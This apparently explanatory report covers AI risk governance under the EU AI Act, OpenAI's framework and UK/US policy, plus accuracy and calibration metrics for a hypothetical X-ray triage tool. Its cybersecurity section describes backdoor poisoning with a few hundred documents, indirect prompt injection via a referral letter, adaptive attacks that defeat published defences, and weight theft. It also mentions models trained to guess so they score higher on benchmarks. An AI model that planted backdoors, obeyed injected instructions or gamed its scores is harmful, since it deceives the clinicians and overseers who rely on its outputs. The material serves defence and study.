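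OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company rewrote in April 2025, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to people with only a basic technical background in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may then deploy the model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These safeguards can include filters that block dangerous answers and monitoring of accounts. A model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat would reach Critical, and OpenAI would need safeguards while still developing it.

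OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

In July 2025 OpenAI treated a new product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Acting as if a capability is present seems the right response when a developer cannot show that it is missing. One drawback is that the filters will sometimes refuse legitimate questions from biologists.

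Thresholds are useful because people can test for them, but setting one still requires an earlier estimate of likelihood. Whoever decides that help for novices calls for strong safeguards, while help for trained chemists does not, already has some view of how many people in each group would try to do harm and how far they would get. Risk also depends on more than capability, since a model that only 200 vetted laboratories can use may pass the same threshold as one that anyone can download. Ziosi and colleagues discuss capability thresholds as a substitute for criteria of acceptable risk, and warn more generally that emerging safety practices for frontier models may undermine established risk management.

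"Sufficiently minimize" leaves the same gap as "acceptable" in Article 9, since OpenAI decides what is sufficient. The company may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise meaningfully. The least careful developer can therefore affect how much protection the others provide.

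An argument based on what models cannot do also stops holding as they improve. In October 2026, the outside evaluator METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

The EU has built the threshold approach into its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. The safety and security chapter is for providers of models with "systemic risk", a category that the AI Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It names four risks that every signatory must assess:

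- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- cyberattacks that a model carries out or makes easier;
- harmful manipulation of people.

For each of these, the provider defines measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin for errors in the assessment and may release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. It sends its framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office.

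The code keeps more of the classical method than the companies' own frameworks do. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm, though they may use words instead of numbers. They write their own criteria for acceptable risk, as the triage tool's provider does, but the harms at issue could reach far beyond a single hospital.

The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. But the AI Act requires every provider of such a model to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whether or not it has signed the code. The 2026 amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though providers do not need its approval before release.

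### Who decides whether a model may be released

In the United Kingdom, no public body has even that power over frontier models as such. The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, is not a regulator and tests models by agreement with their developers. A minister told the House of Commons in May 2026 that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to Westminster Brief's record of the debate. The government's position is that regulators should deal with most AI at the point where people use it, which the minister Kanishka Narayan restated in April in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

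The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee rejected this arrangement as inadequate on 18 November. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The first is the absence of any definition of acceptable harms and levels of risk. Another is the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment. The MPs observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action if the institute and the company disagree about its safety. They concluded that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

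These two gaps need to be filled together. Without a definition of unacceptable risk, a minister with the power to stop releases would have to improvise, and companies could not tell in advance what would fail. Adding only the definition would change little about what the institute does now. The committee also recommends a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. But most of the firms concerned are headquartered in the United States or China, so a British order could keep a model out of the British market without preventing its release elsewhere.

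The United States has come closer to controlling releases, in an improvised way. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which recounts these events, describes the arrangement as a licensing system in practice.

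In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). A developer preparing its next model therefore couldn't know what the government would test for or what result would keep the model off the market. In the UK, another Commons committee, on science, innovation and technology, said the American restrictions had shown that even allies could cut the country off from critical technologies, according to MLex, a regulatory news service.

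Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes compulsory government testing, established in law, of "frontier-defining" models before release, because these models may have new capabilities and governments hold expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. For example, a government laboratory can compare a model's answers about pathogens with classified knowledge of real weapons programmes, which a company normally can't do. The legislation would also set out in advance what the authorities may do with the results. They could begin by asking for more information, tests or safeguards, and go as far as restricting a developer's access to computing power.

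Opponents say this amounts to licensing, and they have a point. If a developer may not release a model until it has taken a government test, and the government can act on the result, the government is granting permission. Medicines and aircraft also need permission, so calling the requirement licensing does little to settle whether it is justified. Those systems have published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. A law on AI testing could provide the same and set a deadline for the testers. The episode in June suggests that without such a law, the government may license models anyway.

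The objection that testing favours incumbents is harder to answer. Preparing for a government test costs roughly the same for any company, but a large one can spread the cost over more sales. Microsoft, which develops models itself, wants governments to build on emerging industry practices and involve industry experts from the start, which could produce tests modelled on what the biggest developers already do. Limiting the duty to models that extend the frontier would help, since few companies can afford to train one and a start-up that adapts an existing model would be exempt. Government control over the tests would also help, and Microsoft accepts that the authorities should keep the final say over requirements. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (2026), the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group go further and want Europe to be able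 to evaluate systems independently of their developers.

Mandatory testing before release may not prevent much harm. In the Commons debate in May, an MP objected that analysis before release had not prevented harm from the chatbot Grok. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons will not reveal that a company has set weak rules for generating images of real people. A model can also pass its tests and become dangerous months later, once somebody connects it to better tools. Mandatory testing therefore can't replace the repeated assessment that Article 9 requires, or rules for the people who use the model.

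The case for compulsory testing of the few most capable models is stronger than the case against it, provided that the law states what counts as failure. It is strongest for open-weight models. The Commerce Department could have Anthropic's models withdrawn because Anthropic still controlled access to them, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and strip out the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Microsoft's focus on models that extend the frontier could leave out open models that only match what a closed one could do six months earlier, even though they lack the protections that made the closed one acceptable. The EU advisers seem to have a better criterion for open-weight models, since they ask for stronger testing wherever a deployment would be difficult to reverse.

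## Accuracy and robustness: choosing a measure and proving that it is met

Every risk estimate for the triage tool starts from how often the tool misses an urgent X-ray. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system such as this one to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare that level, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Recital 74*, part of the Act's preamble, ties "appropriate" to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the duty becomes stricter as competing tools improve. If most triage tools on sale caught 95% of urgent X-rays, a provider would struggle to defend one that caught 80%.

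Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it doesn't prescribe a metric. The same tool can look excellent or poor depending on which metric is chosen.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 chest X-rays through the tool, and 200 of them show an urgent finding. The tool flags 95% of the urgent X-rays (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

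| | Urgent finding | No urgent finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 980 | 1,170 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,820 | 8,830 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Accuracy in the everyday sense is the share of X-rays that the tool sorts correctly, which is 90.1% here. A tool that never flagged anything would score 98%, because 9,800 of the 10,000 X-rays show nothing urgent.

A doctor who opens a flagged X-ray wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. Only 190 of the 1,170 flags, or about 16%, are right, so doctors open roughly six flagged X-rays for each urgent one. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. Test sets often contain a much higher share of urgent cases than a hospital sees, because matching the hospital's share would require collecting huge numbers of normal images. If half the test images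 were urgent, about 90% of the flags would be right. A provider could truthfully declare that 90% figure even though about five in six flags at the hospital would be false alarms.

Sensitivity and specificity are better figures to declare because they don't change automatically with the number of urgent cases. The provider still has to declare both, as in clauses 1 and 2 of the sample clinical profile, because it can raise one by lowering the other. The tool gives each X-ray a score, and lowering the cut-off for a flag raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

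CEN-CENELEC's *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (2026), the draft European standard prEN 18281, warns that a single universal metric would give misleading or even meaningless results. The draft requires a correction, such as balanced accuracy, when one class of image is much rarer than another. For the triage tool, balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The tool scores 92.5% and the broken one scores 50%.

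This is a clear improvement, but balanced accuracy also involves a value judgement. With these numbers, one more missed patient lowers the score exactly as much as 49 more false alarms. That weighting may be reasonable for collapsed lungs, but a provider should choose it deliberately. Any score that combines the two kinds of error has to weight one against the other.

### How many test images are enough

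The tool caught 190 of 200 urgent X-rays, which is exactly 95%. That doesn't prove that it meets a requirement of "at least 95%", because another 200 images could easily have given 186 or 194. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The Wilson interval is a common choice for proportions close to 0% or 100%, where the simplest textbook formula works badly. For an observed share p in n images, its two ends are:

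(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.95 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 91% to 97%, so the result is compatible with a tool that misses one urgent X-ray in eleven.

To show a sensitivity of at least 95% with 200 urgent images, the tool would have to catch 197 of them. If it caught 97%, the provider would need about 460 urgent images. At one urgent X-ray in fifty, someone would have to look through roughly 23,000 to find that many. Specialists also have to agree on which images are urgent, since a mistake in that reference reading either makes a correct answer by the tool count as an error or hides a real one. Proving that a tool meets a strict threshold is expensive, so providers have a reason to declare the observed figure without its interval.

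Clause 1 of the sample clinical profile requires a sensitivity of at least 90% at the lower end of the interval. The tool passes when all 200 images are counted together, but the clause also requires separate counts for women and men. If each group has 100 urgent images and the tool catches 95 of them, each interval starts at about 89%, and the tool fails for both groups. It performs no worse than before, but the provider has too little evidence about each group. At the same hit rate, it would need about 140 urgent images per group to pass.

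A tool with a good overall figure may still deserve to fail, because that figure can hide a serious difference between groups of patients. Suppose 20 of the 200 urgent X-rays come from patients over 85, and the tool catches 15 of those and 175 of the other 180. It catches 190 in total, or 95%, but only 75% of those from patients over 85.

| Patients | Urgent X-rays | Caught | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
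|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 and under | 180 | 175 | 97% | 94% to 99% |
| Over 85 | 20 | 15 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| All | 200 | 190 | 95% | 91% to 97% |

Even with 20 older patients, the two intervals don't overlap, so the gap is probably real. With five, the provider could hardly have found it, and a report of "no significant difference" would have meant very little. A report on subgroups should therefore give the number of cases and the interval for each group, do the same for false alarms, and name the groups too small to judge. A provider that checks thirty groups should expect one or two to look bad by chance, so it should decide in advance which groups to examine and retest any surprising result on new images.

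### Whether the stated confidence is right

Some tools show the doctor a probability with each flag. If the tool is well calibrated, about 90% of the X-rays it rates 90% likely to be urgent are urgent. A doctor who has four flagged X-rays and time to read only one will probably open the one with the highest probability.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises how far a tool departs from this. The provider sorts the predictions into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

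ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. In the example below, each stated probability counts as a prediction that the X-ray is urgent, so "accuracy" is the share of X-rays that turned out to be urgent.

| Stated probability | X-rays | Average stated | Actually urgent | Gap (points) | Gap × share of X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
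| 0–33% | 9,500 | 0.5% | 95 (1%) | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| 33–67% | 300 | 50% | 45 (15%) | 35 | 1.05 |
| 67–100% | 200 | 90% | 60 (30%) | 60 | 1.2 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of about 2.7 percentage points. That is low, even though the tool is right only 30% of the time when it reports 90%, because the easy, normal X-rays make up 95% of the total and outweigh the cases where a doctor would use the reported confidence.

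The result also depends on the bins. With a single bin, the excess confidence at the top partly cancels the shortfall at the bottom, and the ECE drops to 1.8. The CEN-CENELEC draft therefore requires anyone who reports the ECE to state the number of bins. For a tool like this one, the provider should also publish the whole table. Good calibration doesn't make a tool useful. A tool that rated every X-ray 2% likely to be urgent would have an ECE of zero at this hospital but couldn't separate urgent X-rays from the rest.

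### Robust to what?

All these figures describe one set of images under one set of conditions, whereas robustness tests change the conditions. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and surveyed 128 practitioners to work out what a robustness audit needs. They write that a claim of robustness must specify the system or component tested, the behaviour it has to maintain, the pass mark, and the change in conditions. Evidence about one kind of change doesn't establish robustness to another. A tool that copes with grainy images may still fail on tilted ones, so nobody can check the bare claim that "the tool is robust". The practitioners strongly supported nearly all of the proposed requirements, but nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits.

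**Changed data.** The provider can add noise to the test images, lower their contrast, or use images from another scanner. Clause 3 of the sample profile allows sensitivity to fall by no more than 2 percentage points, which is four urgent X-rays in 200. Suppose that with added noise the tool misses six urgent X-rays it had caught and catches two it had missed. It now catches 186, four fewer than before, so it passes. But the interval around that fall runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 5, so the tool could have passed by luck. Clause 3 doesn't account for this because, unlike clause 1, it doesn't mention an interval.

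Adding artificial noise to images is also a weak test of how a system will perform in a new hospital, where the patients, scanners and working practices all differ at once. Testers can partly cover such combinations by sampling many of them. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, describes statistical methods of this kind. Tests on images from hospitals the provider has never worked with still seem to be better evidence.

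If the tool reads the referring doctor's note, testers can reword the note without changing its meaning, for instance from "query collapsed lung" to "rule out pneumothorax", the medical term for the same condition. The tool's flag should stay the same, and the provider reports how often it changes.

Suppose the explanation beside a flag names the correct lung in 95% of runs. If errors were independent between runs, the explanation would be correct in all ten of ten runs for only about 60% of X-rays. Real errors probably cluster on difficult images, which would raise that share, but the provider can find out only by repeating the test on the same X-rays. The provider should report the average accuracy and the number of X-rays for which the results differ between runs.

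Article 15 also requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose doctors recorded a careful diagnosis only for the X-rays that the tool flagged, and the tool learned from those records while treating the rest as normal. It would gradually learn to treat its own misses as correct.

Machine-learning researchers often count resistance to deliberately hostile inputs as part of robustness, whereas the Act deals with it under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis of Article 15, tries to bring the two vocabularies closer together.

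### When the output is text

A sentence can be wrong in more ways than a flag, which is either right or wrong. For example, "Large collapse of the left lung" may name the wrong lung, exaggerate the size of the collapse or report a collapse that isn't there. For generated text, accuracy mainly means factual correctness. Researchers call a language model's plausible but false statements hallucinations.

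In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers explain such errors in two stages.

The first errors come from pretraining, in which a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong at this stage, even if the data contain no mistakes. The proof assumes that the model is reasonably well calibrated. Developers can later train the model to answer "I don't know",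 so the bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. For example, two models might both know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. Model A says "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70, while model B guesses, gets six of them right and scores 76.

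| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Model B | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 4 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, B scores higher, so a developer who wants to top the rankings has a reason to train models like B, even though A is preferable in a hospital. Of ten well-known benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. Other models grade some of these tests and may occasionally mark a confident wrong answer as correct.

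The paper proposes stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns zero, so a model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) if it answers. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a 50% target, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) For the triage tool's explanations, a hospital might want a 90% target, with the line left blank whenever the model's confidence is below that.

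Under right-or-wrong scoring, abstaining is provably never the best strategy. It is less certain how much of the hallucination in real products comes from developers chasing such scores, because a proof and a survey of benchmarks can't measure that. Training experiments do suggest that rewards affect how often models give wrong answers. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

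But a fixed penalty suits only one level of risk. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that earlier work had to train a separate model for each penalty, and describes a method that trains a model to follow explicit confidence targets. It reports competitive calibration and little loss of general ability. With such a model, a hospital could set a high target for diagnoses and a lower one for drafting appointment letters.

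Measured error rates still vary widely. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) gives an "FC rate" for ten small open models, apparently the share of cases in which a model commits to a false answer instead of abstaining. At baseline it ranged from 13% for a Qwen model to 43% for a Gemma model. Larger models did not always have lower rates. Ministral's 14-billion-parameter model had a rate of 38%, against 25% for its 3-billion-parameter one. These figures can't be carried over to the much larger commercial models, or to explanations of X-rays, so a provider needs to measure its own model's error rate on its own images. It should report the share of X-rays left without an explanation alongside the share explained wrongly, because a model that always abstained would make no errors.

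### Which drafts specify the measurements

Three draft standards describe how to calculate measures like these, each for a different kind of task.

| Draft | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Classification, regression, clustering and recommendation | Under enquiry; will replace a 2022 specification on classification |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Draft of March 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Language processing | Comment period ended on 4 November 2026 |

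The triage tool's basic counts fall under ISO's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*. The vision draft refers to that document for accuracy, precision (also called positive predictive value) and recall (also called sensitivity), and adds several dozen image metrics. It requires that others be able to reproduce every quantitative result, and calls for test data that represent real operating conditions. It also gives typical ranges for some metrics to help readers interpret them, but these ranges aren't pass marks.

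The language draft (comment dates from the Finnish standards body SFS, 2026) is less helpful for the tool's explanations. The contents list in DIN's *Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems* (2026) includes question answering, summarisation and protocols for human evaluation. It has no heading for factual correctness, although that could come under its quality or error criteria. For generated sequences, it lists measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the wording of an output with a reference text. On such measures, "collapse of the left lung" is very close to "collapse of the right lung", so a provider will need human readers or some other check on the facts.

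None of these three is the general standard for accuracy and robustness under Article 15. That standard was planned as Part 2 of the "AI trustworthiness framework". The project began in May 2025, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* still lists it under the old title. The committee has since renumbered the series. In July 2026, Portail Qualité listed Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight. DIN now lists accuracy as Part 4 (prEN 18229-4) and, in a separate entry, robustness as Part 5 (prEN 18229-5), both with a start date of 4 August 2026.

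Readers can easily consult the wrong document, because the March draft on computer vision and a non-binding guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, still cite Part 2 for robustness. The new start date also leaves little time before the high-risk duties begin, though the committee can presumably reuse work from the old Part 2. Part 4's scope, as given in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is not specific to any sector, so the triage tool's threshold will still have to come from a clinical profile.

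### Contaminated tests and ordinary use

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are also in the data a model was trained on. The score then partly measures memorisation. General-purpose models are trained on huge amounts of web text, where popular benchmarks circulate, and the provider of a triage tool built on one usually can't inspect that data. The provider's own images can cause the same problem. If one patient's X-rays are in both the training set and the test set, the tool may recognise that patient's pacemaker instead of the disease.

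The best protection against contamination is a private test set that the provider collects after training, from new hospitals as in clause 1. Secrecy makes the result harder for outsiders to check, which conflicts with the reproducible tests that Bisconti and Galisai want. The provider could solve most of this problem by giving the test set to an assessor, who runs it without publishing it. Contamination usually raises scores, so a poor result on a public benchmark still counts against a system, but a good result alone is weak support for buying a medical tool.

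CEN-CENELEC acknowledge in the vision draft that a clean test can still be a poor guide to how a system performs in use. They distinguish a model's results on labelled images from its effect on the whole application. Even if a model flagged X-rays with a sensitivity of 95%, patients might wait just as long as before if nobody opened the flagged X-rays until the end of the shift. What the doctors add or miss has to be measured separately.

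Once the tool is in use, the easiest thing to monitor is the share of X-rays that it flags, which is 11.7% in the example. A jump to 18% after the hospital buys a new scanner would show that something has changed. Misses are much harder to monitor, because there are only 10 among the 8,830 unflagged X-rays. A hospital that rechecked 500 of those at random would have a more than even chance of finding no misses. Under clause 4 of the sample profile, doctors read nearly all the unflagged X-rays within 24 hours, so the hospital could also use their readings to count the misses that they recognise.

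One hospital's count would still be small. With 10 misses expected in 10,000 X-rays, the hospital would see 15 or more about 8% of the time even if the tool had not changed. Across twenty such hospitals, 200 misses would be expected, and chance would not credibly explain 300. Normally, only the provider deals with all twenty hospitals.

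## Cybersecurity: attacks on AI systems and the required defences

A low average error rate is poor evidence that an AI system is secure, because accuracy tests normally assume that nobody is trying to make the system fail. A triage tool that catches 95% of urgent X-rays misses one in twenty because those images happen to be difficult. An attacker can search for such an image, or make one, and reuse the method once it works.

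A hospital needs ordinary computer security, such as access controls, software updates and backups, whether or not it uses AI. But an AI tool adds new points of attack. Someone who alters the training data can change how the tool behaves without touching its code. A thief can copy the model weights, the files that store the results of expensive training. And if the tool reads text, such as a referral letter, an attacker can steer it by putting instructions in that text.

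Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The draft standard for this duty is prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), which went out for comment in May 2026. The German public enquiry ran until 15 July, according to DIN. The draft covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves networks, servers and passwords to existing standards.

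### Classes of attack

The draft takes its classes of attack from Article 15. The examples in the table are invented.

| Class | What the attacker does | Example with the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulates the data a model learns from, or data it looks up while in use | Relabels images of collapsed lungs as normal |
| Model poisoning | Manipulates a ready-made component that the developer builds on | Tampers with a free image model that the provider downloads |
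| Adversarial input, or model evasion | Makes small changes to an input so that the model gets it wrong | Alters an urgent X-ray so that it looks the same to a doctor but the tool doesn't flag it |
| Confidentiality attack | Extracts or infers training data, weights or hidden instructions | Works out from the tool's outputs whether a certain patient's X-ray was in the training data |
| Exploitation of model flaws | Uses a weakness in the model itself | Marks an X-ray as coming from a portable machine, which the tool has learned to treat as urgent, to move a patient up the queue |

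The Act doesn't define "model flaws", and the class overlaps with others, because every successful adversarial input exploits some flaw in the model.

### From assets to acceptance criteria

Under the draft, a provider would work through a fixed sequence. For the triage tool it might go like this:

1. Assets: the provider describes where the tool runs and who can reach it, then lists what needs protection, such as the training images, their labels, the weights and the private test set.
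2. Vulnerabilities: it looks for weaknesses in those assets. Partner hospitals, for example, can upload training images that nobody checks.
3. Threats: it asks who might use each weakness, and how. A criminal might corrupt the tool and demand a ransom.
4. Risks: it combines the probability and severity of each attack, decides which risks it can accept, and passes the results to the wider risk management that Article 9 requires.
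5. Measures: it chooses defences against each relevant class of attack.
6. Tests: it attacks its own tool, or hires others to do so, and repeats the tests at set points in the tool's life.
7. Acceptance criteria: it compares the results with criteria for passing, and documents the whole process.

The fourth step is harder here than for accidents, because the provider doesn't know how many criminals are interested in hospital software. Attackers also adapt, so fixing one weakness changes what they try next.

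An acceptance criterion has to specify how strong an attacker the system must withstand. Suppose two outside testers have ten working days to attack a tool that flags urgent X-rays. They can send it X-rays but can't see its weights. The tool passes if they can make it miss no more than four of 200 urgent X-rays that it normally catches by altering the images in ways a radiologist would not notice. The same tool might fail badly if the testers had a month, or a copy of the weights. A certificate that the tool "passed adversarial testing" would mean very little without those details.

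The draft has a clause on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and it is meant to provide objective criteria for judging whether a defence is adequate. But its clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which leaves little room for thresholds for particular uses. Any figure for X-rays would probably have to come from a clinical profile, like the accuracy threshold.

Providers may also replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if they justify this in the technical documentation. Some flexibility is sensible while the defences are immature. The weakness is that the provider writes the justification and, for most high-risk uses in Annex III, also carries out the conformity assessment.

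### Defending against poisoned data

For each main class of attack, the draft sets out measures under five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Suppose the triage tool's provider retrains it every few months on X-rays from partner hospitals, and somebody with a stolen account uploads mislabelled images. The provider's defences could include these:

- Prevent: accept images only from verified accounts, record where each one came from, and have a second reader check a sample of the labels.
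- Detect: look for unusual changes in the uploads, such as one hospital reporting far fewer collapsed lungs than before, and run each retrained version on a test set that no partner can alter.
- Respond: stop the retraining, return to the last good version and warn the hospitals.
- Resolve: remove the suspect images, retrain the tool from a clean copy, test it again and close the route that the attacker used.
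- Control: limit how much damage an undetected attack can do, for example by capping the share of images from any one hospital and having doctors read the unflagged X-rays within 24 hours.

The last heading matters because detection often fails. A skilled attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The tool would score as well as before on a clean test set because none of the images contains the trigger.

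*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Developers of large language models used to take some comfort from that assumption, because it meant that poisoning a bigger model would take more documents. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into that text, designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

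The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. It worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but not reliably with 100. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of its training data.

The experiment has important limits. Commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is easy to produce and to notice, and a backdoor that quietly inserts a weakness into software might need more documents, although the researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests. They also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's filters, and the backdoor would have to survive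 later training. Still, a developer can no longer argue that its model is safe from poisoning because its dataset is huge. Defences should be able to catch a few hundred bad documents, which a filter designed to detect only large-scale contamination would miss.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably determines which parts the model will treat as instructions. A well-written database program, by contrast, keeps commands and data apart, so it treats a patient's name as data whatever characters the name contains.

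Prompt injection exploits this. In the direct form, the attacker types instructions to the model. In the indirect form, the attacker puts the instructions into something the model will read later, such as a web page, an email or a referral letter. If a letter contained a sentence telling the model to describe the lungs as clear, the model might do so in the explanation beside the triage tool's flag. The doctor who opened the X-ray would have done nothing wrong and might never see the sentence.

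Developers can train models to ignore such instructions and add filters that look for them. Both help, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one through in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300.

Published results may also overstate how well the filters work. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve recent defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the earlier tests had mainly used fixed sets of known attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued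 in December 2025 that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection and should design systems assuming that some attempts will succeed.

The better defence is to limit what a deceived model can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes one such system, CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted documents but can't use tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks actions that break a policy, such as sending a confidential file to an address found in an email. On a benchmark of office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with provable security, while a similar system without the defence completed 84%.

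For many businesses, that guarantee would be worth losing 7 percentage points. But somebody has to write the policies, and the design doesn't stop an injected sentence from distorting a summary that a person then reads. In the triage tool, the model that writes the explanations should not be able to change a flag, open other patients' records or send messages. A successful injection could then only produce a false sentence, though that might still mislead a tired doctor.

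The draft standard prEN 18282 defines both forms of prompt injection, but it covers threats to generative AI in only about a page, without the five headings it uses for the other classes. That coverage looks thin for systems that read documents and act on them.

### Protecting model weights

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, and the developer has no more control over the copy than over a published open-weight model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, identified 38 distinct ways of stealing weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting an unknown software bug. They proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a developer at that level could probably stop.

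| Level | The developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and restricting how data can leave the servers that hold them. The researchers thought the companies could not reach SL5 at the time and expected that they would need help from national security agencies to do so.

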